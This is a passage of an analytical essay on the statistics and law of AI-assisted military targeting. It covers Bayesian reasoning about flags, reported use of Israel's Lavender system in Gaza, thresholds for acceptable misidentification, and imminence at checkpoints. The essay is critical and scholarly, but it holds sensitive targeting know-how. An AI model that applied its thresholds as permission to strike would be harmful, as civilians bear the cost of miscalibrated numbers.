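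Many real cases fall in between. Intercepted calls and location data can both come from the same phone, even though they look like separate sources. If a fighter has given that phone to his brother, both may point to the brother. Suppose the second source also wrongly flags half of the people whom the first wrongly flags. The second source's ratio then falls from 9 to 1.8 (90% divided by 50%), and a flag from it raises the probability to only about 25%.

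Staff can also count evidence twice without noticing. If they search only around a position that has just fired, they raise the base rate, which makes each flag more reliable. They cannot then cite the person's presence near that position as further support, because the higher base rate already accounts for it.

In its comments on Holland Michel's work, the ICRC doubts that an attacker who relies on a single output can meet the duty to assess all available information. It recommends designing aids so that users can check an output against another source. The same reasoning supports Wolf's advice to give reviewers features that the aid has not used. Only new features add evidence, though rechecking the aid's own data may still reveal a fault in them.

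### Moving the cut-off

Wolf illustrates the trade-off between false positives and missed threats with an aid that looks for a set of incriminating features. Of the people who show the complete set, 99% are targets, but only half of all targets show it. If the staff accept anyone who shows at least 90% of the features, they find more targets but also flag more civilians.

When staff lower a cut-off, the flags they add are less accurate than the new overall average. In the vehicle example, 75 of the 157 flags at a cut-off of 60 are launchers, or 48%. Lowering the cut-off to 50 brings the total to 91 launchers out of 318 flags, or 29%. But only 16 of the 161 added flags are launchers, or 10%. An accuracy figure measured at one cut-off is therefore a poor guide to the candidates that a lower one adds.

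The cut-off may also change without the user choosing it. Holland Michel mentions the possibility of threat assessment tools that adjust their own thresholds to the time of day or to how close friendly forces are. Such changes may be justified, since a missed threat is more dangerous when troops are nearby. But a flag would then be weaker evidence at some times than at others, and a commander would need to know which threshold had produced it.

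### Lavender as officers described it

Most of what outsiders know about Israel's use of its Lavender system comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who were involved in using AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. RUSI, a London defence think tank, pointed out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully check such claims without access to the military's systems.

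According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

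A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described constant pressure for more targets and said that on days when nobody's rating was high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, and B. said the number depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". With a broader definition, the system began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

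About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For suspected junior militants, B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man.

Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or another tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the model examples of suspected militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. The model can rank people in that group by how closely they resemble the examples, but to turn the ranks into probabilities, developers must assume how many militants the group contains. Human Rights Watch considers the method inadequate for identifying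 lawful targets.

It is unclear what a rating was supposed to measure. Wolf treats it in one place as the probability that a person is a militant, and in another as the extent to which the person shows the incriminating features. These could differ widely, since someone with 80% of the features is not necessarily 80% likely to be a militant.

The war also changed what some of the features meant. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours. A recent change of address may have been suspicious before then, but afterwards much of the population had one. One of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war. Unless the developers adjusted the model, address and phone changes would have become much weaker evidence. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*,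 warns that any quoted success rate can mislead because the data behind it keep changing.

### The Israeli military's response

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives the military could attack. It denied using any AI system to identify terrorists or to try to predict whether a person is one. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A longer statement, IDF (2024), presents the military's data tools as a way to make its operations more precise.

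The denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer said before the war. Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Abraham quotes what appears to be the same talk, a private lecture at Tel Aviv University: "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The speaker added that people make the final decisions.

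There is good evidence that Israel had a tool that scored people and used a cut-off. It is much less certain how far officers relied on it in late 2023, because the evidence for that comes from unnamed sources. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) compares the two accounts. Both could be partly true, since a military can have a directive that requires independent checks and officers who skip them.

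The disagreement about checks matters a great deal for the arithmetic, because analysts could have turned a weak flag into a strong case if they examined each name using separate evidence. The IDF argued in a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, that the better it can compile pieces of information, "the more accurate the process is". That is true when the pieces are independent, but compiling them adds little when they all depend on one phone.

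In September 2026, the German site netzpolitik.org published *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". A rating can create that appearance because it attaches a separate number to each person. Whether there was a real decision behind each number depends on the checks, which the IDF and the officers disagree about.

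### What a 10% error rate could mean

The reported 10% error rate is ambiguous because Abraham defines it in two ways. In one passage, he writes that the sample showed Lavender was 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. In another, he writes that 10% of the people it marked were not members of Hamas's military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry might count as correct under the wider definition and as an error under the narrower one.

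The narrower definition is closer to the law. The IDF's statement describes lawful targets as members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly participate in hostilities. If the checkers counted any link to Hamas as a success, more than 10% of the people marked could have been civilians. The training data may have had the same problem. A source who worked with the data science team told Abraham that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. A model trained on those examples would tend to flag other people who communicate like civil defence workers.

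Under either definition, the 10% is a share of the people Lavender marked, not of Gaza's civilians. If the rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked in error, or roughly one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. A spokesperson could therefore make the same performance look poor or excellent by choosing which figure to cite. Viveros Álvarez points out that even a low error rate puts thousands of civilians at risk when a system produces targets on this scale.

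Chance variation in the sample is a fairly minor problem. With 300 people in a random sample, for instance, a result of 90% would have a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points. It matters more that the public account omits several facts about the test:

- **The cut-off.** If the staff tested Lavender at a high cut-off and later lowered it, the people they added would have included a larger share of errors.
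- **The evidence the checkers used.** If they worked from the same intercepts and phone records as the software, they may have measured agreement rather than accuracy.
- **The missed threats.** A sample of marked people cannot show how many militants the system overlooked.

The way the checkers judged each case is especially suspect. If about 2% of residents were militants, Lavender could wrongly flag no more than about 0.2% of everyone else for 90% of its flags to be right. A high cut-off might achieve that, though it would miss many militants, but such a low error rate is hard to reach for a model that relies on phone habits and social contacts.

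Even a sound average has limited use in an individual case. One of Abraham's sources summarised the approach as "you know that statistically it's fine". If an officer knows only that Lavender marked a man, and the test was fair, 90% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the mark is correct. It is no longer reasonable if the officer learns that the man's rating barely passed the cut-off or that he recently got his phone from a cousin. An officer who does not look at the underlying data will not learn either fact.

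The reported 20-second check could not fill this gap, because it tested only whether the target was male and so could not distinguish a civilian man from a militant. The army assumed that the military wings had no women, so every real militant would pass. If half of the people marked in error were women, the check would double the odds that a person who passed was a militant, raising the probability from 90% to about 95%. But a model trained on male militants may already have given women low ratings. In that case, nearly all the people marked in error were men, and the check added almost no evidence.

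A correct rating also does not show who is in a building. According to the officers, another tool, called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted staff when those people entered their family homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function, and warned that phone location data are not accurate enough to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. If Lavender were right about 90% of the people it marked, and the tracking were independently right 90% of the time, the probability that the marked person was a militant and was in the house would be 81%.

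## Setting an acceptable probability of error

Whether an 81% chance that a militant is in a particular house justifies a strike depends on how much a correct strike would achieve and how much harm a mistaken one would do. Schmitt and Schauss expressed this comparison as an inequality that sets a minimum probability of being right for any given benefit and harm. For most planned strikes, the minimum is high. But when a threat is grave enough, the same reasoning allows soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians, and philosophers disagree about how to prevent that.

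### The inequality

In words, the value of the desired effect times the probability of achieving it must exceed the value of the unintended harm times the probability of causing it. In symbols:

**VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH**

The value of the desired effect (VDE) is what the attack would gain for the operation, which can change from day to day for the same target. Cutting the enemy's communications gains less if the enemy has a back-up system. Attacking troops who are retreating in disarray usually gains less than attacking those who are still fighting. The value of the unintended harm (VUH) is the harm to civilians or other protected people and objects if the attacker has misidentified the target.

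The two probabilities break down further:

**PDE = PTI × PKD × NKD**

**PUH = PTM × PKD**

PTI is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, and PTM is the probability of a misidentification. PKD is the probability that the strike kills or destroys what it is aimed at. NKD, the nexus, measures how closely that death or damage is connected to the effect the attacker wants.

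Schmitt and Schauss illustrate the terms with the example of an insurgent commander thought to be in a building. Live drone video of the commander entering it gives a higher PTI than an informant's report from several days ago. PKD is higher for a wooden building than for a concrete one, which is less likely to collapse. NKD is low if the group would soon find an able successor, unless the attacker needs only a short disruption while another operation starts.

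The inequality covers only the harm from misidentifying the target. If the identification is certain, the right-hand side is zero, but the attacker still has to consider bystanders under the separate rule of proportionality.

Schmitt and Schauss say that applying their formulas mechanically "would badly distort our intent". They believe the value of an attack's effect cannot be expressed mathematically, and they decline to judge standards such as "more likely than not". They therefore derive no threshold, although their inequality implies one.

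### The threshold it implies

Let p be the probability that the identification is correct, so that 1 − p is the probability that it is wrong. A person is equally vulnerable to a weapon whether or not the attacker has identified them correctly, so for people PKD is usually the same on both sides and cancels out. Write B for the benefit of a correct strike (VDE × NKD) and H for the harm of a mistaken one (VUH). The inequality becomes:

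**p × B > (1 − p) × H**

If r is the harm of a mistaken strike divided by the benefit of a correct one (H/B), this rearranges to:

**p > r / (1 + r)**

Equivalently, the odds of a correct identification must be better than r to 1, which is convenient because Bayes' rule also gives its answer as odds. The table shows three threat levels, assuming that all lives count equally, that a mistaken strike kills one civilian, and that the benefit of a correct strike is the number of deaths it prevents.

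| Illustrative target | r | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| A minor fighter, where 19 correct strikes would prevent one death | 19 | 95% |
| Someone apparently about to kill one person | 1 | 50% |
| Someone apparently about to kill four people | 1/4 | 20% |

Anything that reduces the benefit of a correct strike raises the threshold. If killing an insurgent leader has only half the expected effect because a deputy is ready to take over, r doubles. Where r was 1, the required probability rises from 50% to 67%. For buildings, PKD may not cancel. If a planner mistakes an ordinary house for a hardened bunker and chooses a weapon that would destroy the bunker half the time but the house every time, r also doubles.

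In the earlier example of men leaving a firing position, 90% of the aid's flags were correct, which is enough when r is 1 but not when it is 19. In the example of the town of 10,000 people, about 16% were correct, which fails even the 20% test.

### When the target is probably a civilian

The 20% threshold is hard to accept. Suppose 100 cars approach a checkpoint in the same suspicious way, and 25 of the drivers are bombers who would each kill four soldiers. Firing on every car would kill 75 innocent drivers and save 100 soldiers. Each driver's 25% chance of being a bomber exceeds the threshold, so the inequality permits every shot. The threshold falls further when more lives are at stake. If a bomb could kill 99 people, r is 1/99 and the threshold is 1%.

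Schmitt and Schauss do not discuss a case like this. Their one firm minimum is a ban on speculation, which would not protect the drivers if solid evidence supported the 25% figure.

*Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) had already criticized this kind of reasoning, which it calls the "Balancing Approach". The approach can permit soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. Haque argues that it does so because it ignores two moral differences, one between killing and letting die, and the other between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. Soldiers who shoot the drivers intentionally kill 75 innocent people, whereas soldiers who hold their fire fail to prevent the bombers from killing 100. Many people accept the first difference in ordinary life, where a surgeon may not kill one patient to obtain organs for four others.

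The threshold can reflect the difference in two ways. One is to give killing extra weight, for example by counting the killing of a civilian as four times as bad as failing to prevent a death, so that r becomes 4r. The other is to set a floor, a minimum probability that applies however much is at stake. The table uses a floor of 50%, which the probability would have to exceed.

| r | Balancing alone | With killing weighted four times | With a 50% floor | With both |
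|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/99 | 1% | 4% | 50% | 50% |

Even with extra weight, a large enough threat still pushes the threshold towards zero. A floor of 50% prevents this, because soldiers may not fire on someone who is probably a civilian, whether the suspected bomb could kill four people or 400. Norway's "more likely than not" test works this way.

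Haque uses both devices, though the figures of four and 50% are only illustrations. The floor is reasonable belief, which probably requires more than a bare majority of the evidence, and Haque raised it slightly in a later book. Except in rare cases, killing a selected individual who poses no immediate threat requires "conclusive reason" to believe that the person is a combatant.

In *Deontological Distinction in War*, Ferzan (2019) accepts the need for a floor but would define it as a preponderance of the evidence, because relying on what soldiers believe creates conceptual and practical problems. Ferzan also argues that giving killing extra weight above the floor is double-counting, and that even if it were not, the extra weight should be small because soldiers have special duties to protect one another. The double-counting objection seems weaker at low threat levels. When r is 19, a 50%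 floor changes nothing, so the extra weight is the only part of the rule that reflects the special wrong of killing.

At the checkpoint, a floor would require soldiers to hold their fire and lose 100 comrades to spare 75 drivers. A commander who relies on the British proviso about protecting troops would probably reject that rule. But the example assumes that the soldiers can only shoot or do nothing. A second barrier further down the road would give them time to find out more.

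### Waiting for more information

The inequality compares an attack with no attack, but an attacker can often wait. Suppose that waiting would settle whether the target is lawful, but at the cost of a share d of the benefit, because the target might escape or strike first. The attacker would then keep 1 − d of the benefit and avoid the harm of a mistake altogether. Attacking at once is better only if:

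**p > r / (r + d)**

If waiting means certain loss of the opportunity, d is 1 and the formula is the same as before. Otherwise the threshold is higher.

| r | Opportunity certain to be lost | 50% likely to be lost | 10% likely to be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 1/4 | 20% | 33% | 71% |

The disturbing 20% result therefore assumes that the soldiers must either fire now or lose the chance to stop a bomber. If they could check the car first with only a 10% risk of losing that chance, they would need to be 71% sure before firing at once. That is well above the 50% floor, even without giving any special weight to killing.

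More information rarely removes all doubt, but it does not have to. Suppose planners are considering strikes on 100 buildings, each with an 80% chance of being a barracks, and judge destroying a civilian building to be three times as bad as destroying a barracks is good. The threshold is 75%, so the inequality permits all 100 strikes, which would on average hit 80 barracks and 20 civilian buildings.

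If the planners wait a day, they can consult an independent source that flags 90% of barracks and 10% of civilian buildings. If they then strike only the buildings it flags, they would hit 2 civilian buildings. Even if the troops had left a tenth of the barracks by then, the strikes would hit about 65 that were still occupied. With each civilian building counted as minus three, waiting scores 59 points and striking at once scores 20, so a strike that passes the inequality can still be a poor choice.

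The law also favours waiting. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, says that attackers should treat people of doubtful status as civilians "until further information is available". Haque goes further, arguing that soldiers must take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty. In his view, they must then take extra precautions unless these would increase the risk to themselves substantially more than they reduced the risk to civilians. Soldiers who cannot or will not do this must hold their fire.

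Commanders partly control how much they lose by waiting. A drone that keeps watching a building makes it less likely that the occupants will leave unseen, and software that finds a second source in minutes makes checking quicker. A headquarters can use the time that software saves to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets. Forces also impose some of the loss on themselves, for example when a daily quota makes every delay look damaging. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force which deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse failing to take precautions. By that argument, a loss created by a quota should not count towards d.

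### From one strike to a campaign

A commander who accepts 95% certainty as enough for a strike also accepts some mistakes over the campaign. If 1,000 strikes all only just meet that threshold, each with a 95% chance of a correct identification, about 50 will hit the wrong target. If their probabilities are spread evenly between 95% and 100%, about 25 will.

If US forces had been 95% sure of each of the 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, they would have misidentified about 650. The real error rate may be very different, since a warship is much easier to identify than a person. The number of mistakes also doesn't give the number of deaths, because one misidentified building may hold a hundred people. For such a building, r has to reflect everyone who might be inside.

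By the headquarters' own valuation, strikes that barely pass the threshold achieve almost nothing overall. When r is 19, the 950 correct strikes in the example bring 950 units of benefit and the 50 mistakes do 50 × 19 = 950 units of harm, so the net result is the same as carrying out no strikes.

The threshold should also change during a campaign. Commanders usually attack the most valuable targets first, so later strikes tend to bring less benefit. If the remaining targets are worth half as much, r doubles from 19 to 38 and the threshold rises from 95% to about 97%. The Israeli officer who described Lavender's use in Gaza reported that staff did the opposite, lowering the threshold when they ran short of targets.

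The 50 mistakes are an average, and the actual total is likely to differ more from it if the strikes share a source of error. If the mistakes are independent, the total will usually be between about 36 and 64. Suppose instead that the 1,000 strikes fall into 20 groups of 50, each relying on its own database, and that each database has a 5% chance of being so outdated that all 50 of its targets are wrong. Each strike still has a 95% chance of being correct, and the expected number of mistakes is still 50, but there is a 36% chance of no mistakes and a 26% chance of 100 or more.

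An officer who reviews strikes one at a time cannot tell these two campaigns apart. But in the second campaign, a single confirmed mistake means the other 49 targets from the same database are wrong too. That is a strong reason to stop using a source after its first confirmed error until someone finds the cause.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to a defence of autonomous weapon systems (AWS), Bo (2025) stresses that human and machine errors are often linked. Bo quotes the law professor Rebecca Crootof, who found that errors in equipment, data and communication "compound each other". For example, a wrong label in the training data can cause the software to raise a false alert, which then leads an analyst to read an ambiguous video as confirmation. Multiplying separate error rates for the software and the analyst would understate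 the risk, because the analyst is most likely to fail when the software already has.

### The objection to numbers

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, objects to translating complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds, such as limits on expected civilian deaths. Dorsey worries that numbers will crowd out humanitarian concerns and that commanders will rely on them instead of their own reasoning. Decision aids could make this worse because they work quickly and at scale. The objection applies equally to r, which, like proportionality, sets civilian harm against military gain.

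Similar doubts are much older than these aids. When states negotiated the proportionality rule in the 1970s, some delegates complained that it required comparing things with no common measure. In *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses how to divide risk between soldiers and civilians. He sees no advantage in stating a doctrine on this with "artificial or contrived precision", because nobody can know the relevant probabilities even approximately.

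A force that uses a scoring aid has already chosen a threshold, like the one Wolf describes for Lavender. That threshold sets the trade-off between false positives and missed threats, even if whoever chose it didn't think of it in those terms.

Staff can also work backwards from a cut-off to the value of r that would justify it. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, one that scored 80 had a 76% chance of being a missile launcher. If staff strike every vehicle that scores 80 or more, they are acting as if destroying a lorry were about three times as bad as destroying a launcher is good. In an area where only 2% of vehicles are launchers, a vehicle with the same score has a 36% chance of being one, so the same cut-off implies an r of about 0.6. Staff who kept that cut-off would be treating lorry drivers there as if they mattered about a fifth as much as those in the first area, without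 anyone having decided to do so.

This calculation applies only if a flag leads to a strike. If an analyst merely uses the flag to decide where to look, a false positive wastes a few minutes and a low cut-off is sensible. The more often people approve flags without adding evidence, the closer the cut-off comes to being the real evidence threshold.

So a system that already depends on numbers will still depend on them if people refuse to discuss them. But the reply does not show that anyone can measure r, and Dorsey and McMahan have a point here. How much this matters depends on the threat level. If planners know only that r is between 10 and 40, the threshold is between 91% and 98%, which is still useful guidance. If soldiers facing a possible attack know only that r is between 1/2 and 2, the threshold could be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

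Rough numbers can also be used more reliably to rule out a strike than to justify one. A flag in the town of 10,000 people would justify a strike by itself only if killing a fighter did more than five times as much good as killing a civilian does harm. An officer doesn't need to know r exactly to reject that for an ordinary fighter who threatens nobody. Meeting the threshold is weaker evidence that a strike is justified, because the probability may be poorly calibrated and r may be a guess. A commander who treats meeting it as permission to strike makes the mistake that Dorsey fears and that Schmitt and Schauss warned against when they published the formula.

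### "No worse than a human"

Armed forces could try to avoid choosing r by requiring only that a machine make no more mistakes than people do. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller made a similar comparison in 2023 in defence of autonomous weapons. Heller expects them to identify targets more accurately than people do because they lack human biases and emotions, and argued that the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for the weapons' mistakes matters only if it is greater than with human soldiers.

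Bo replies that nobody has the figures for such a comparison. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, partly because of military secrecy, and states have not agreed on a tolerable error rate. Bo asks whether a weapon becomes inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50%, or only at 70%. Accuracy figures for machines are weak too, since a rate measured on one sample may not hold in new conditions. Human Rights Watch adds that formal methods and simulations can only partly test AI systems.

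Bo also thinks that comparing human error with machine error is a mistake. People choose the training data and the features, software proposes the targets, and people approve them, so many errors come from people and software together. Bo considers the potential for error greater with targeting aids such as Lavender than with autonomous weapons, because of the speed and scale at which staff use them. The law also requires judgements about context, which a system does not make just by classifying objects well.

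The lack of data is a reason to collect some, and research on courts shows how. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024) compared three ways of deciding whether to require cash bail: judges alone, a risk score alone, and judges who had seen the score. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. The score alone would probably have led to more false positives (unnecessary cash bail) than the judges' own decisions, with generally no significant difference in false negatives.

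These results do not apply to war, but the same three-way comparison can be used there. In an exercise where the organisers know what every object is, they could give the aid to only some teams and count both kinds of error. This would partly answer Bo's objection, because it would measure people and software together. It would not show how the same teams would perform against an enemy trying to deceive them.

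Even with good data, matching human performance would be a weak standard. Suppose a staff strikes 100 targets without an AI aid and errs on 5% of them, but with the aid it strikes 1,000 and errs on 4%. Although the staff is more accurate with the aid, it makes 40 mistakes instead of 5. Those mistakes may also be more clustered, because copies of one model can repeat the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, while different analysts tend to make different ones.

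The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. What is feasible depends on the means available, so the law does not adopt the human benchmark either. Suppose a staff could use its AI aid to cut errors from 5% to 1% by checking each target for longer. To defend a 4% rate, it would have to show that the extra checking was not feasible, not just that people used to make more errors.

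## Imminence and hostile intent when a machine gives the warning

How sure soldiers must be before firing at once depends on how likely they are to lose the chance if they wait. Rules of engagement address this through the requirement of imminence, which permits force in self-defence only if a threatened attack is close enough. American forces define imminence more loosely than many of their allies do, so they have more room to treat a decision aid's early warning as permission to shoot.

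### What the American definitions permit

Under the US standing rules, troops may defend themselves against a hostile act, meaning an attack, or hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent attack. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. The rules treat force that would impede the recovery of American personnel or vital government property the same way as an attack.

According to the summary in *Rules of Engagement*, soldiers who meet a hostile act or hostile intent should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but they don't have to. They may use more force than the threat involves, but no more than a decisive response requires. The condition about time matters here because an early alert gives soldiers time they would otherwise lack.

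*Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, criticises the American wording as vague, because it explains "imminent" only by what the word need not mean, and broad, because it sets no limit on how far off the attack may be. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with military personnel and other experts. Earlier American rules and NATO's rules were narrower. The Pentagon had planned to publish a revision in 2014, but the 2005 rules are still in use.

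### Ordinary behaviour in Afghanistan

In *When Looks Could Kill*, Gaston (2017) used more than 75 interviews with soldiers, lawyers and observers to compare how American, British, French and German forces applied these ideas in Afghanistan. Most European countries derive a soldier's right of self-defence from domestic law, which defines it narrowly. European troops often needed separate authority in their rules of engagement to respond to hostile intent, and policy or tactical restrictions frequently denied them that authority. Many also held back because they feared prosecution at home.

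A French commander described a shepherd who was clearly reporting a convoy's position by phone as it left its base. The commander called this a hostile act but would not have given the order to shoot, and thought many other international forces would have fired. A coalition that shares one decision aid could therefore send two units the same alert and get different responses, each correct under that unit's rules.

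Narrow rules have drawbacks too. A British soldier told Gaston that such rules meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". According to a human rights investigator, armed gangs in the Central African Republic taunted French troops because they knew the rules would keep the troops from intervening.

The broad reading led soldiers to kill people who were doing nothing unusual. Troops in Afghanistan shot civilians who came too close to convoys, ran away during night raids or dug irrigation ditches. In Helmand, a British journalist watched an American patrol shoot a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can, a container that bomb-makers also used. The man had no weapon or bomb parts. A former senior US commander who led training in Afghanistan argued that a woman who shines a light on soldiers breaking into her home at night is showing hostile intent, because she is "illuminating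 me to the enemy".

Nobody outside the military knows how many deaths such misreadings caused. The Harvard clinic used UN figures for three kinds of operation that often involve judgements of hostile intent. Between 2008 and 2013, these operations killed 2,050 Afghan civilians, about 70% of all the civilians killed by the Afghan government's forces and their international allies. Air strikes killed 1,513 of them, searches and night raids 332, and incidents at checkpoints and convoys 205. Some of those strikes and raids will have had nothing to do with hostile intent. But a US Defense Department study that Gaston cites found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were a leading cause of civilian casualties.

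The yearly total fell from 593 in 2008 to 186 in 2013. The clinic credits part of the drop to new orders on checkpoints, night raids and air strikes. So commanders can reduce these errors without changing the definition, although such orders last only as long as the campaign.

The Afghan record would also make dangerous training data. If developers trained a model to recognise hostile intent from soldiers' own reports, the farmer at his ditch would be labelled a bomb-layer, and the model would learn to repeat that mistake unless an investigation had corrected it. US Army guidance from 2012 calls for investigations that do not simply defer to the judgement of the troops involved.

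### Three legal grounds for force

Lawyers use "self-defence" for two different rights, and soldiers often use it for a third ground that does not require imminence at all.

A state has a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter "if an armed attack occurs". The narrowest reading requires that the attack has begun. A looser reading goes back to the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed on the American side of the Canadian border in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) treats imminence as a sign of necessity, because the closer an attack is, the less likely anything short of force can stop it.

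Some states and scholars would drop the requirement that the attack be close in time. In *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025), Michael Schmitt defends a "last window of opportunity" test. Under it, a state may strike first if its opponent can attack and intends to, and if the last chance of an effective defence is about to pass. Schmitt accepts that this reinterprets the older law, and he still considers it unlawful to attack a state solely because it is about to acquire a dangerous capability.

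Kevin Jon Heller replies in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) that at most four states have endorsed the test, while the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement reject it. The movement's statements that Heller quotes condemn pre-emptive attack in general and do not name the test, but they are hard to reconcile with it. Heller also objects that the test is too easily stretched. When Schmitt applied it to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, an opponent had to have an existing capability to attack, but for Iran in 2025 it was enough that the country was likely to acquire a nuclear weapon in the near term.

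Israel described its June 2025 strikes on Iran as taking the last window of opportunity. According to Just Security, it appears to have relied on another such window for the renewed strikes in 2026. Both claims could be true if Iran rebuilt in the meantime, but a standard that lets a state claim a last window more than once is a weak limit on the use of force.

A soldier's personal right of self-defence comes from domestic criminal law and the human right to life. The law of armed conflict hardly covers it, because that law gives soldiers a separate ground for using force. They may attack enemy fighters at any time, and civilians while those civilians take a direct part in hostilities.

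Two American officers, John Cherry and Michael Rizzotti, argue in Articles of War's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) that if soldiers reasonably conclude that a driver speeding at a military checkpoint is attacking them, they may fire because the driver is taking part in hostilities. The soldiers need not show that they were defending themselves. Cherry and Rizzotti worry that troops who think only in terms of self-defence will hesitate to fire on lawful targets, such as a fighter who has just left a gun battle. A pocket card that commanders issued to more than 150,000 troops in Iraq in 2007 encouraged this habit by mentioning hostile acts and hostile intent but not targets that are lawful because of their status.

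Reclassifying the driver removes the need for imminence, but the soldiers still have to decide whether the driver is attacking or the car has bad brakes. Cherry and Rizzotti also relied on the old American position that the law contained no presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon reversed that position in 2023.

The legal ground for using force determines what an alert has to establish. Distance does not matter when an alert matches a person to a list of hostile fighters. But an alert that a car is behaving suspiciously supports only a judgement about the driver's conduct, and a driver who is a kilometre away has done very little.

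### What sensors measure and models infer

Schmitt's three conditions and the older requirement that the attack be close in time together divide imminence into capability, intent, timing and the remaining chances to stop the attack. Decision aids assess only some of these well.

| Element | Question at the checkpoint | What sensors can measure | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Is there a bomb in the car? | The car's size, or a weapon in plain view | What is in a closed boot |
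| Intent | Does the driver mean to attack? | Nothing directly | The driver's purpose, from the route, the driving and past incidents |
| Timing | When would the car arrive? | Distance and speed | When an attack that has not started will start |
| Remaining chances | What could still stop the car? | The positions of barriers and troops | How the driver will react to a warning |

Machines are best at estimating when something will arrive, but a precise arrival time can be mistaken for evidence of hostile intent. A display can count down the seconds as precisely for a family on its way to market as for a bomber. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes tracked an approaching airliner and still mistook it for an attacker.

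The remaining chances depend largely on things the soldiers know about their own side, such as whether there is a second barrier and how quickly they can close it. An aid that lacks this information can calculate when the car will arrive, but not the time that matters, which is when the soldiers must fire.

The same division applies to states. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) expect algorithms to be good at detecting a cyber attack in progress, because it leaves measurable patterns in network traffic. Predicting a conventional attack is much harder. Satellite images can show how many tanks are near a border, but governments also move tanks to bluff. Deeks and colleagues cite Iraqi troop movements towards Kuwait in the 1990s as an example.

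### The checkpoint at 200 and at 1,000 metres

A car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 11 metres a second. Soldiers who first notice it at 200 metres have 18 seconds before it reaches them. If a camera and detection software pick it out at 1,000 metres, they have 90 seconds. They cannot use all of that time, because a bomb can kill from a distance and they may have to stop the car before it comes within, say, 50 metres.

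| Car first seen at | Time to act at 40 km/h | Time to act at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 14 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1,000 metres | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |

In 14 seconds, the soldiers can flash a light and see whether the driver reacts. In 86 seconds, they can also send up a flare, drag a barrier across part of the road and take cover. Each step gives an innocent driver another chance to stop and gives the soldiers evidence about anyone who keeps coming.

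Suppose 20 of every 10,000 cars carry a bomber and bombers never stop. Most innocent drivers stop at the first signal, and most of the rest stop at a later one.

| The driver has | Innocent drivers left | Bombers left | Chance that the driver is a bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approached the checkpoint | 9,980 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Ignored the light | 499 | 20 | 4% |
| Also ignored the flare | 100 | 20 | 17% |
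| Also driven round the barrier | 10 | 20 | 67% |

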